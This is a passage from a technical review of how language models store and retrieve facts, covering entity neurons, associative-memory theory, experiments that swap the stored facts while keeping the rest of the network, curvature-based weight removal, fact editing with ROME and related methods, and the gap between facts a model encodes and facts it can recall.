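Yona and colleagues tested whether the model used these neurons by multiplying each one's activation by a negative number. For Barack Obama's neuron, a factor of −3 cut a score for recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, negative scaling substantially reduced recall of the matching entity without severely damaging the model overall. Yona and colleagues treat this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but the test is harsher than switching a neuron off, because a negative factor makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual output. The result shows that the neuron specifically affects recall of facts about Obama, but not that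 the model needs the neuron to recall them.

In the injection test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then activated one entity's neuron at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, activating the right neuron brought the answer into the model's top five next tokens 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% both with the average vector alone and with another entity's neuron activated. Using the top five neurons for an entity instead of one hardly helped. Misspellings of Obama's name mostly led to his usual neuron, and "Paris" in several scripts mostly led to the Paris neuron, so these neurons respond to more than one exact string of tokens.

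The 63.3% is probably too high for normal conditions. For each entity, the researchers tried nine activation strengths, from 1 to 200 times the usual distance from the average, and reported the best result, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. The controls still rule out the possibility that any strong activation would have produced the answer.

Other models gave weaker results. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, but it is a direct descendant of the original. Outside the Qwen family, far fewer neurons passed:

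| Model | Passed the ablation test (of 200) | Of those, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Some of the neurons may respond to a word more than to an entity. Japan and the Empire of Japan reasonably share a top neuron, but so do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at that word. Many of the 200 entities are also countries and cities with one-word names, so the model has little to combine. Nanda and colleagues chose athletes because a model usually has to combine common parts to recognize their names. Qwen has neurons for Michael Jackson and Will Smith that passed the ablation test, so the finding isn't limited to easy names. In Pythia, however,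 a single Michael Jordan neuron in layers 2 to 6 would probably have stood out as important for all nine facts about him, and none did.

### What an address explains

If Qwen does have a single neuron for Obama, that neuron could work in two ways. It might store his attributes itself, as the idealised Michael Jordan neuron does, since its value vector has thousands of numbers and therefore plenty of room. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge. Or the Obama neuron might write only an address, a pattern that means "Obama" and that later layers use to find his wife and his birthplace.

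Both accounts predict that activating the neuron will bring back facts about Obama, so the injection test can't distinguish them. Yona and colleagues favour the address account, and describe the neurons as giving access to factual circuits spread across the model. Other evidence also makes this more likely than a complete record, though none of it comes from Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia, different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan, and his sport became clearer over several layers. *Darkness Visible* (2026) tested an earlier claim that "knowledge neurons" store individual facts, and found that in GPT-2 these neurons route information instead. A direct test would activate the Obama neuron while holding the later MLPs at their average outputs. If the model still gave the same answers, the neuron's own output would have to contain them.

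An address explains how the model finds a fact, much as a page and line number explain how someone finds an entry in a telephone directory. It gives a circuit diagram a readable node, labelled "Obama", where Nanda and colleagues found none. This is progress on retrieval, but it doesn't shorten the list of values. Knowing which neuron stands for Obama wouldn't let anyone work out whom he married.

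A list of neuron addresses also takes up space. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 110,000 neurons, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. That is about ten times as many bits as an athlete's sport takes in the Pythia study, and about a third of the 47.6 bits of attributes for each person in Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies. An address is therefore worth storing only for an entity with many facts attached, which fits the finding that popular entities are more likely to have one. Some of these bits record only the arbitrary numbering of neurons, since renumbering the neurons in a layer would change the list without changing the model's answers. But even a lookup step with one labelled neuron for every name would have to store which names belong to real entities, because nothing in the words themselves shows that there is a famous Tim Duncan but no famous Tim Jordan.

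## Experiments that change the facts and keep the machinery

A swap experiment tests whether a network's retrieval machinery still works with different facts. The researcher replaces all the stored facts, keeps the rest of the network fixed and checks whether the network gives the new answers. If the researcher draws the new facts at random after training, the fixed part can't contain them, so correct answers show that it can retrieve facts it doesn't hold.

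Ablation can't show whether a component stores a fact or merely passes it on, because removing either kind of component can do the same damage. A swap is meant to replace the facts and keep the machinery, but it can fail just because the researcher wrote the new facts in a format that the rest of the network can't use. Even a successful swap may have replaced some of the machinery along with the facts, so it doesn't show that the original machinery could have used the new facts.

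### Storing facts in one matrix

A swap is easiest to interpret in a small network whose designers know where the facts are. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out the theory for one such design. An associative memory stores pairs of vectors and returns the second vector of a pair when it receives the first. They give each key x a random vector e_x of length 1 and each value y a random vector u_y, and they never adjust these vectors. All the facts go into one matrix:

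W = sum over all keys x of u_f(x) e_xᵀ,

where f(x) is the value that belongs to x. Multiplying W by e_x gives u_f(x) plus some interference from every other fact, and the answer is the value whose vector best matches the result.

The interference is small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In d dimensions, the dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d. Each of the other facts therefore adds about 1/d to a wrong answer's score, with a random sign, and N facts together add about √N/d. The right answer scores about 1. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the typical interference is 0.1, so the right answer usually scores highest by a wide margin. Vectors exactly at right angles would not interfere, but only 1,000 of them fit in 1,000 dimensions.

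Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts such a matrix can hold grows almost in proportion to its number of entries, and that the same is true of an MLP. Changing the facts requires changing only the matrix or the MLP, because the vectors don't depend on which value goes with which key.

They then built a one-layer transformer around this kind of memory. Each prompt contains one subject and one relation among irrelevant tokens. Attention picks out the two relevant tokens, and either the MLP or attention's own value matrices can store the answers. The machinery that picks out tokens has to grow with the number of subjects plus the number of relations, while the store has to grow with their product. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the sum is 4,112 and the product is 65,536. The machinery is much smaller than the store, but it still grows with the number of subjects because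 it has to identify which tokens are subjects.

In their experiments, trained models with smaller MLPs could still recall nearly every fact if they had more attention parameters, so the architecture doesn't require facts to be stored in MLPs. The later paper *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) finds that gradient descent can also reach near-optimal storage in a one-layer model with random embeddings, at least under favourable conditions.

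### Replacing the whole MLP

The MLP that Nichani and colleagues constructed can need far more parameters than the counting bound requires, and their proof assumes evenly spread vectors. Dugan and colleagues found a more efficient construction that works for almost any set of key and value vectors:

1. Use a random projection to give each value a short code. The code needs only some multiple of log V numbers to keep V values distinguishable, even if the original vectors have thousands of dimensions.
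2. Choose half of the encoder's weights at random. Solve a system of linear equations for the other half, so that each key produces the code of its value.
3. Multiply the code by a fixed random matrix, the decoder, to get a vector that matches the right value better than any other.

Each number in the code takes about 2K weights for K keys, so the total grows as K log V. This matches the growth rate of the counting bound if the value vectors are well spread out. Crowded vectors need longer codes and therefore more parameters. Only the growth rate matches, and the constructed MLPs are far from the smallest possible. In the paper's tests, MLPs trained by gradient descent stored the same facts with about one-twentieth as many parameters.

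The construction separates machinery from content even inside the MLP. A random seed and a short program can describe the random weights, and if the same keys and values are paired differently, only the weights from the linear equations change. This resembles the hash-and-lookup hypothesis that Nanda and colleagues tested in Pythia, because the random weights scramble the keys and the remaining weights map the results to answers. The construction shows that a network can work this way, but the 20-fold difference in efficiency suggests that trained MLPs use a more efficient method.

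Dugan and colleagues next put a frozen fact-storing MLP inside a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of the model to use it. Each input had one key among junk tokens, and the model had to give the matching value at the end. After training, they replaced the MLP with one that stored a different table. The model gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, for tables of 256 to 16,384 facts, as long as the MLP was large enough. The accuracy figures come from the best of four training runs at each size.

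Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to change the transformer to get this result in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. For example, they removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP, and fixed attention's value and output matrices so that these only passed vectors along. They explain that attention could otherwise have stored facts too. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can keep its facts in one replaceable part, but not that ordinary training would lead it to do so.

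A second test used sentences about books and their authors. The transformer also had a small trainable layer for ordinary language and a router that chose between this layer and the fact-storing MLP. When the researchers swapped in an MLP that stored different authors for the same books, the model gave the new author more than 99% of the time. Its loss on the other words rose by only about 3%.

A swap can also change some facts and keep the rest. In a later version of this test, Garcia and colleagues replaced 10% of the facts. They scored whether the new facts took hold, whether they also worked in other phrasings and whether the unedited facts survived. Swapping the MLP scored 0.999 out of 1, while the best existing editing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. The comparison favours the swap, because the swap uses a full list of the facts to write into the new MLP. AlphaEdit requires no such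 list, and nobody has one for a commercial language model.

### Why a full store is hard to use

An MLP can store a fact that the transformer around it fails to retrieve. Dugan and colleagues define an MLP's capacity as the share of a table of facts that it stores, and its usability as the share of those stored facts that the transformer gets right. Spreading crowded vectors further apart before training the MLP increased capacity, but usability fell. The MLPs that stored more facts were also more sensitive to small changes in their input.

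Garcia and colleagues explain that attention doesn't deliver exactly the vector for "France", because it also picks up a little of the surrounding text. The MLP therefore has to score the right value above every other value by a margin large enough to survive this noise. In one test, an MLP stored every fact as soon as all the margins were above zero, but the transformer couldn't retrieve them reliably until the margins were larger.

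For evenly spread vectors, they prove that the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √(F log F / (m d)),

where F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons, d is the dimension and C is a constant. The part after the minus sign is interference. Raising this guaranteed margin from just above 0 to 0.5 means halving the interference, which takes four times as many parameters for the same facts. The growth rate stays the same, but a store that other components can use needs more space than one that works only with perfect inputs.

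The part that learns to use such a store can be tiny. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts like "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", where the model must infer the relation from the examples and then recall the missing answer. In their theoretical analysis, the researchers freeze an MLP that already holds the facts and train just 13 numbers, which determine how much attention each position gets. The number of training sequences needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of facts, and in experiments eight sequences were often enough.

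Retrieval in general needs more than thirteen numbers. In this experiment, the prompts have a fixed layout, every token's vector is at right angles to all the others, and training shows the model the correct relation as an intermediate step. Much of the retrieval also happens in the frozen MLP, which can recover any one of the subject, relation and answer from the other two. Still, the model learns to use the whole store from a few examples, without practising on each fact.

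### A selector that works on new facts

Ravfogel and colleagues ran the opposite swap, keeping the MLP and changing the embeddings. Their theoretical construction stores the facts in the embeddings and uses the MLP only to select among them. To test whether training produces this arrangement, they trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Each relation randomly matched the subjects one-to-one with a shared pool of 4,096 attributes, so no rule could predict an answer.

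They then looked for the attributes in the trained embeddings. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from a subject's embedding to the vector of the right attribute and tested it on subjects left out of the fit. These maps were almost perfect whenever the network was large enough to learn the facts. Each embedding was therefore roughly a superposition, a sum of the subject's attributes with one term per relation. In an invented example, Michael Jordan's embedding would be "basketball" in the form used for sports, plus "United States" in the form used for countries, and so on.

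Changing one term in the sum showed that the network used this structure. When the researchers changed an embedding by the smallest amount that should replace one relation's attribute, the network usually gave the new attribute for that relation and kept its answers for the others.

To swap the facts, they froze the trained network and drew new random ones. They calculated each new embedding with a formula instead of training it, solving for the vector from which the old linear maps would read the new attributes. The frozen MLP then answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy, while random guessing would be right once in 4,096 times. The MLP therefore works as a selector even for facts it wasn't trained on.

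Using a formula rather than training matters here because a table of embeddings has enough free parameters for training to compensate for almost any MLP. The researchers also trained networks whose input embeddings stayed at their random starting values, which forced the facts into the other weights. In some of these networks, retraining the embeddings on new facts restored high accuracy, even though the MLP had stored facts. The formula could not compensate in this way, and its accuracy in these networks was close to chance.

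The formula's linear maps come from the network's original embeddings, so the researchers needed the old facts to find out what format the selector reads. The formula is also only approximate, because with 128 dimensions and 16 relations it has to satisfy 2,048 equations with 128 unknowns. Some wrong answers after the swap may therefore come from the formula rather than the selector, so the accuracy may understate how general the selector is.

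### Where the bits are

In the theoretical construction, the embedding dimension and the MLP's width grow only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. But every subject has its own embedding, so the total number of embedding parameters is the number of subjects times that dimension, and the construction does not beat the counting bound.

The numbers for the largest experiment make this concrete. A relation that pairs 4,096 subjects one-to-one with 4,096 attributes is one of 4,096! (4,096 factorial) possible pairings. Specifying it takes

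log₂(4,096!) ≈ 43,250 bits,

so 16 relations take about 692,000 bits. Networks with trained embeddings learned all of these facts at dimension 128. Their input embeddings then contain

4,096 × 128 = 524,288 numbers,

which have to hold about 1.3 bits each. That is well within the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so there is nothing paradoxical about the result.

The MLP at this size has about 131,000 weights. At 2 bits each, they could hold only 38% of the facts. The output embeddings, a separate table of 524,288 numbers, have room for some of the facts, but the swap makes it unlikely that they store any, because the table stayed the same while the facts changed.

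Doubling the number of subjects from 4,096 to 8,192 raises the dimension in the theoretical construction by only 8%, from 1,153 to 1,249. But the embedding table grows 2.17-fold, from 4.7 million to 10.2 million numbers, while the information in the facts grows 2.19-fold. The content has moved from the MLP to the embeddings without shrinking. The construction also stores it inefficiently, using 72 numbers, each +1 or −1, for every attribute, when 12 bits are enough to choose among 4,096 attributes.

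Nichani and colleagues leave embeddings out of their count, which is reasonable because theirs are random and contain no information about the facts. Once training can adjust the embeddings, they have to be included. Ravfogel and colleagues do this in a bound for questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of X?", when the model answers without writing down intermediate steps. With N subjects, R relations, W bits in the attention and MLP weights, and D bits per embedding, their bound can be rearranged as

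W + (N + R) D ≥ (R − 1) N log₂(N / 2.718).

The left side is the total for the weights and the embeddings. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, this total must be at least about 649,000 bits, however the model divides it between them.

Chained questions can also make a model store more than this minimum. Their construction answers any two-step question in one pass with a small MLP by giving each embedding room for 16 × 16 = 256 answers, although all of these follow from the single-step facts. If the model instead writes down the intermediate name, it can look up that person's embedding and reuse the same selector, so it doesn't need to store the two-step answers.

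### When the embeddings are too small

The two kinds of storage also fail differently. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks with too few dimensions to learn all the facts and classified every wrong answer. At dimension 48, the network answered 59% of the questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, like giving a person's workplace when asked for their birthplace. Only 0.37% of random errors would be of this kind. The correct attribute typically ranked third among the 4,096 candidates.

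A crowded superposition should produce this kind of error. The network finds the right subject's embedding, but the terms overlap too much for the selector to separate them. In networks with frozen random embeddings and similar overall accuracy, only 39% of errors were of this kind.

The pattern would probably look somewhat different in a language model. In these experiments, all 16 relations share one pool of attributes, so the network can't reject an answer for being the wrong type. A language model can easily reject "basketball" when the answer should be a country, and Chughtai and colleagues found heads that raise the scores of answers of the appropriate type. A language model might instead give the wrong city when two cities are connected with the same person. Ravfogel and colleagues haven't yet tested this.

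### Two places for the same facts

The swaps by Dugan and Ravfogel give opposite answers to where the facts are:

| | Dugan and colleagues | Ravfogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facts are | MLP | Subject embeddings |
| What the MLP does | Looks up and stores | Selects by relation |
| What the swap replaces | The whole MLP | The subject embeddings |
| What keeps the parts separate | Changes to the architecture | Training finds the division |

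These results don't conflict, because each network stored its facts where its design or training allowed. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the embeddings, the network needed a dimension of 512 to learn all 16 relations, which gave its MLP about 2.1 million weights, 16 times as many as at dimension 128. An MLP's size therefore doesn't show how complicated retrieval is unless we also know whether the MLP stores the facts.

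The embedding swap by Ravfogel and colleagues is better evidence that machinery and content can be separated than the swap by Dugan and colleagues. Dugan and colleagues replace the lookup together with the answers, which shows only that the rest of the transformer doesn't contain the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues leave the component that does the selecting in place. Lack of space elsewhere doesn't explain why their networks put facts in the embeddings. Two relations contain only 86,500 bits, and the attributes were still easy to read from the embeddings when the MLP had about 4.7 million weights, the largest size they tried. Why training prefers this arrangement is an open question, posed in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), since storing the same facts as plain associations can be just as compact and easier for training to find.

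Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same structure in five pretrained language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the first token of an answer from the vector at the end of an entity's name, then tested the probes on new entities. On facts from Wikipedia that the models knew, probes at the best layer predicted the right token 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The probes were most accurate about three-quarters of the way through the network.

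These probes show only a correlation, and some of their success has little to do with stored facts. In a separate test on attributes of people, a probe scored 1 when the right token ranked first, 1/2 when it ranked second, and so on. The average was 0.69 at the best layer, but it was already 0.44 at the input embeddings, before the model had processed the name. The attributes tested included gender and language, and a first name often reveals the former and suggests the latter.

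It is also hard to generalize from these small networks to real models because every subject in the synthetic experiments is a single token. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on sentences about real entities, and probes could read 71% of the answers from the embeddings when each word had its own token, compared with over 97% when each entity had a single token. In a large language model, the early layers have to combine the tokens of a name first. If a later layer then acts as a selector, the facts it selects from must already be in those early layers, probably in their MLPs. One model could therefore use both designs, with early MLPs storing the facts and later components selecting among them. The synthetic swaps can't test this because their networks have only one layer.

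## Separating knowledge from processing in trained language models

The swap experiments on one-layer networks are hard to repeat on a full language model, because nobody has a complete list of its facts or knows which weights hold them. Researchers have used less direct methods, such as removing parts of the weights to see which abilities suffer, rewriting single facts, comparing what models store with what they can recall, and building models with a separate memory for names and phrases.

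### Removing weights that few inputs use

If a combination of weights stores a single fact, disturbing it should worsen the model's predictions on far fewer texts than disturbing the machinery for grammar or general retrieval would. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used this difference to sort the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data.

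They measured curvature, which is how sharply the loss (the model's prediction error) rises as the weights move in a given direction. In an invented example, one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts. Another has a curvature of 100 for one of those texts, a memorised poem, and 0 for the rest. The second direction's average curvature is only 0.1, compared with 1 for the first. Directions that serve memorisation therefore look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many texts.

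Computing the exact curvature of billions of weights is impractical, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the vector *a* entering the matrix and the gradient *g* at its output, which describes how the loss would respond to a change there. They then computed

A = average of a aᵀ and G = average of g gᵀ.

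The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that carry most of the input, and those of G are the output directions that affect the loss most. Pairing any eigenvector of A with any eigenvector of G gives a component of W that reads from one direction and writes to the other. Its estimated curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. Ranking the components requires no labels of memorised text, though they used memorised passages to choose the layers.

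| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The two rows for factual questions are the most useful comparison. Both use TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only one includes the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Even with the page, the model has to understand the question and find the answer, so the extra loss without it comes from something specific to recall from the weights.

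The edited model made arithmetic errors even when its reasoning was intact. On one word problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It may make these errors because the original model memorises sums, or because exact calculation needs weights that few other inputs use.

The damage also varied between kinds of fact. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its starting value. Merullo and colleagues connect this with how often facts appear in training. But they ordered the relations by how easily a linear map can read them, which only roughly follows frequency, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains the difference. The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues also failed most clearly on chief executives.

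A vision model gave a cleaner test, because the researchers had planted the memorised content themselves. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising. After the edit, the model gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The model evidently had both a general rule for recognising images and stored exceptions, and the edit removed mostly the exceptions.

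The language model divides much less neatly. It kept at least three-quarters of its performance on most recall tests, so most of the facts don't depend on the removed components. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (which is higher when predictions are worse) from 19.0 to 22.8. It changed only late layers, whereas much of the lookup step happens earlier. Some of the lost facts may still be in the weights, and the edit may have damaged only the machinery that extracts them. Merullo and colleagues caution that low-curvature directions could contain precise, sophisticated procedures as well as memorised content.

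### Do recall and reasoning use different layers?

If knowledge and processing occupied separate parts of a model, the division might fall between layers. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) looked for such a division in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their recall prompts included questions such as "What is the capital of France?". Their reasoning prompts included questions that supplied the facts and required an inference, and puzzles about the grammar of unfamiliar languages.

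They identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on each kind of task, then disabled them:

| Disabled components | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those linked to recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those linked to reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random selection of equal size | −2% | −2% |

Separate machinery would produce this pattern, but with only 30 prompts of each kind, a drop of 15 percentage points is four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and later ones handle reasoning. Their own list of consistently specialised layers contradicts this, with layers 1, 2 and 18 listed under reasoning and fifteen others, from layer 3 to layer 25, under recall.

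*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared activity in the same model across 24 benchmarks. The share of near-zero values in the lowest layers seemed to differ from benchmark to benchmark. When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, much of that variation disappeared and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks didn't differ significantly on this measure with or without the added text.

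They did find a difference with linear probes trained to predict the correct multiple-choice option from the model's activations just before it answered. In three models, the probes did well on two knowledge benchmarks. On two reasoning benchmarks, they did about as well as always guessing the most common option, except in Qwen, where they did somewhat better. Swapping prompt templates between the knowledge and reasoning benchmarks didn't remove the gap.

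The same layers could retrieve facts and solve mathematics problems and still produce that result. A model can often retrieve a fact before it writes anything, but it may need to write out several steps to solve a mathematics problem, so there is no finished answer for the probe to detect beforehand. Wang and colleagues didn't disable or replace any components, and they present their findings only as associations.

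### Rewriting one fact

Fact editing comes closer to a swap, because it changes an answer while leaving nearly all the weights alone. Meng and colleagues, who used causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts, introduced an editing method called ROME at the same time. It treats the output matrix W of one MLP as an associative memory. The key *k* is the vector that reaches this matrix at the last token of a name, and *m* is an output that would make the model give the new answer. The simplest change that links them is

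new W = W + (m − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k).

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *m*. For another name with key *k′*, the output changes in proportion to k·k′, which is small if the two keys are nearly at right angles. ROME also uses statistics about other names to limit side effects. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads changes over several layers and can edit many facts at once.

ROME worked well, and many people took this as confirmation that the facts were where causal tracing had found them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact separately, edited it at several different layers, and scored each edit by

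(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is the probability of the new answer. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6, its usual setting, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. An edit at layer 6 was no more successful for facts that tracing located there. The correlation was in fact slightly negative, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. Knowing which layer they had edited explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

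These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods whose success varied more, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

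An edit may override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Information about an entity accumulates in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough signal from one layer can outweigh what the others add. The edit would then mask the old fact rather than replace it. A successful edit shows that later processing can use an answer written into the entity representation, which is some evidence for a reusable retrieval mechanism. It doesn't show where the old answer was stored or that it has been erased.

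### What fails to follow an edit

If someone edits a language model to change which football team Lionel Messi plays for, the model's answer about which league he plays in may have to change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built a test of such consequences from several thousand edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model could already recall the necessary facts before the edit.

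New facts carried over well to other names for the same entity. If an edit gave the musician Prince a new sibling, the model usually gave the same sibling for "Prince Roger Nelson", and accuracy on such questions was at least 86.8% in every setting. Most other consequences failed. These are ROME's averages for GPT-2:

| Question after giving Prince a new sibling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences, such as who the new sibling's siblings are | 26.5% |
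| Facts about the new answer, such as the professions of Prince's siblings | 37.9% |
| Questions that reach Prince indirectly, such as the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Facts that should stay the same, such as Prince's mother | 37.6% |

The indirect questions probably fail because the edit is in one layer and takes effect when Prince's name produces the right key there. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, and by the time the model has identified him as the founder, the computation may already have passed that layer.

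An edit can fail to update a fact's logical consequences for a simpler reason. If two related facts appear often enough in the training data for a model to store them separately, changing one leaves the other as it was. This fits the finding that logical consequences are harder to get right for popular entities, which appear more often in training data. In GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of these consequences right for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for popular entities.

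The same models answered much more accurately when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues began the question with "Imagine that" and the altered fact. With this prompt, LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, reached 82.5% accuracy on the randomly chosen facts, averaged over the kinds of question, compared with 48.7% with ROME. Much of the machinery for drawing consequences evidently works with facts the model has never stored, but an edited weight matrix doesn't supply the new fact in a form that this machinery can use everywhere.

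Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, argue that edits may not store facts at all. They tested nine recent methods on edits such as changing the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They also answered "English" to the positive question when the edit sentence was "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". All nine methods did much worse when the models were asked whether the new statement was true or false.

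Liu and colleagues conclude that editing ties a name to a word, largely regardless of the words between them. That seems to describe the edits correctly, but Chughtai and colleagues found a similar component in ordinary recall, subject heads that promote an entity's attributes whatever the question. An edit may strengthen this crude association without also strengthening the parts that normally limit it.

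Repeated editing can also damage reasoning. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models trained to reason before they answer. After 100 successive edits, most methods had reduced the models' accuracy on reasoning tests almost to zero, although AlphaEdit held up better. A hundred facts are a tiny share of what such a model stores, so if the edited matrices held only facts, the edits should have left reasoning intact. Either these matrices also take part in reasoning, or the edits also change vectors that reasoning depends on. In both cases, current methods can't replace the content of a full model while keeping the machinery.

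### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied storage and access using only the models' behaviour, so they could include models whose weights are not public. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To check whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the answer appears. The model then either continued the sentence or answered a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on at least one of these two tasks. For the fact to count as known, the model had to meet the same threshold on each of four other questions, asked without the article. For one fact, two of these questions asked where Oasis played its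 first gig, and two asked in reverse which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 95% | 98% |
| Encoded, but not recalled directly | 34% | 26% |
| Encoded, but not recalled even with reasoning | 12% | 11% |

When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5 recalled about 64% of the encoded facts it had otherwise failed to recall, and Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58%. Across all the models designed to reason, the range was 40% to 65%. Reasoning helped far less with facts that weren't encoded. Since each fact involves only one step, Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps models reach what they have stored, and seldom lets them deduce the answer. *Thinking to Recall* reached a similar conclusion by examining the reasoning itself.

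Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, which require a model to pass at least one of two tasks for encoding but all four of another set for recall. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would meet the first standard 99% of the time and the second only 66% of the time. These figures are close to GPT-5's, although the hypothetical model has no special difficulty accessing facts. Real results on questions about the same fact are surely correlated, which makes the effect smaller. On the two direct questions alone, GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded, so the gap doesn't disappear, but 34% probably overstates it.

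The article itself also provides information. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess from the text, but even a partial hint can help a model that has stored only some of the bits. The "95% encoded" figure applies to facts from Wikipedia, which developers are very likely to include in training. Li's harder questions show that large models still lack many lesser-known facts.

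The pattern of failures is better evidence for a division. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 90.7% of those from the least viewed fifth, a gap of about 8 points. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 77.8% from the most viewed pages but only 52.9% from the least viewed pages. The definitions are the same for both groups, so they can't easily explain why the gap in recall is three times as large. In Google's Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters reduced the share of facts that weren't encoded from 85% to 23%, while recall failures became more common.

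GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed, but with multiple-choice answers the reversed questions were slightly easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has stored the association in both directions but can't retrieve it in one of them. However, a model could answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the direct association. Asked which of four bands first played at a certain club, it could recall where each one first played and pick the match. Similarly, someone with a telephone directory could check which of four people has a certain number, but would struggle to find the number's owner without a few names to try. Reasoning may help for the same reason, because it lets the model suggest bands and check them.

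A second directory sorted by number would solve that problem without adding any new facts. But a network that answers in one pass can't re-sort its whole store for each question. It may have to use parameters for a second index, and training may build one only for associations that often appear in reverse in the training data. Some failures to retrieve stored facts could therefore come from missing index entries, which would make part of the retrieval machinery as fact-specific as the content.

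### A model with a lookup table

Cleaner tests might be possible if developers gave the lookup its own component. Engram, which researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), adds a large table of vectors to a mixture-of-experts model. It works in four steps:

1. Take the last two and the last three tokens of the text so far, treating variants such as upper and lower case as the same.
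2. Put each sequence through several hash functions, which turn it into row numbers in the table. Two phrases may share a row under one function, but they are unlikely to share rows under all of them.
3. Join the vectors from those rows into a single vector *e*.
4. Compare *e* with the model's current vector *h* and add the result to the residual stream only as far as the two agree.

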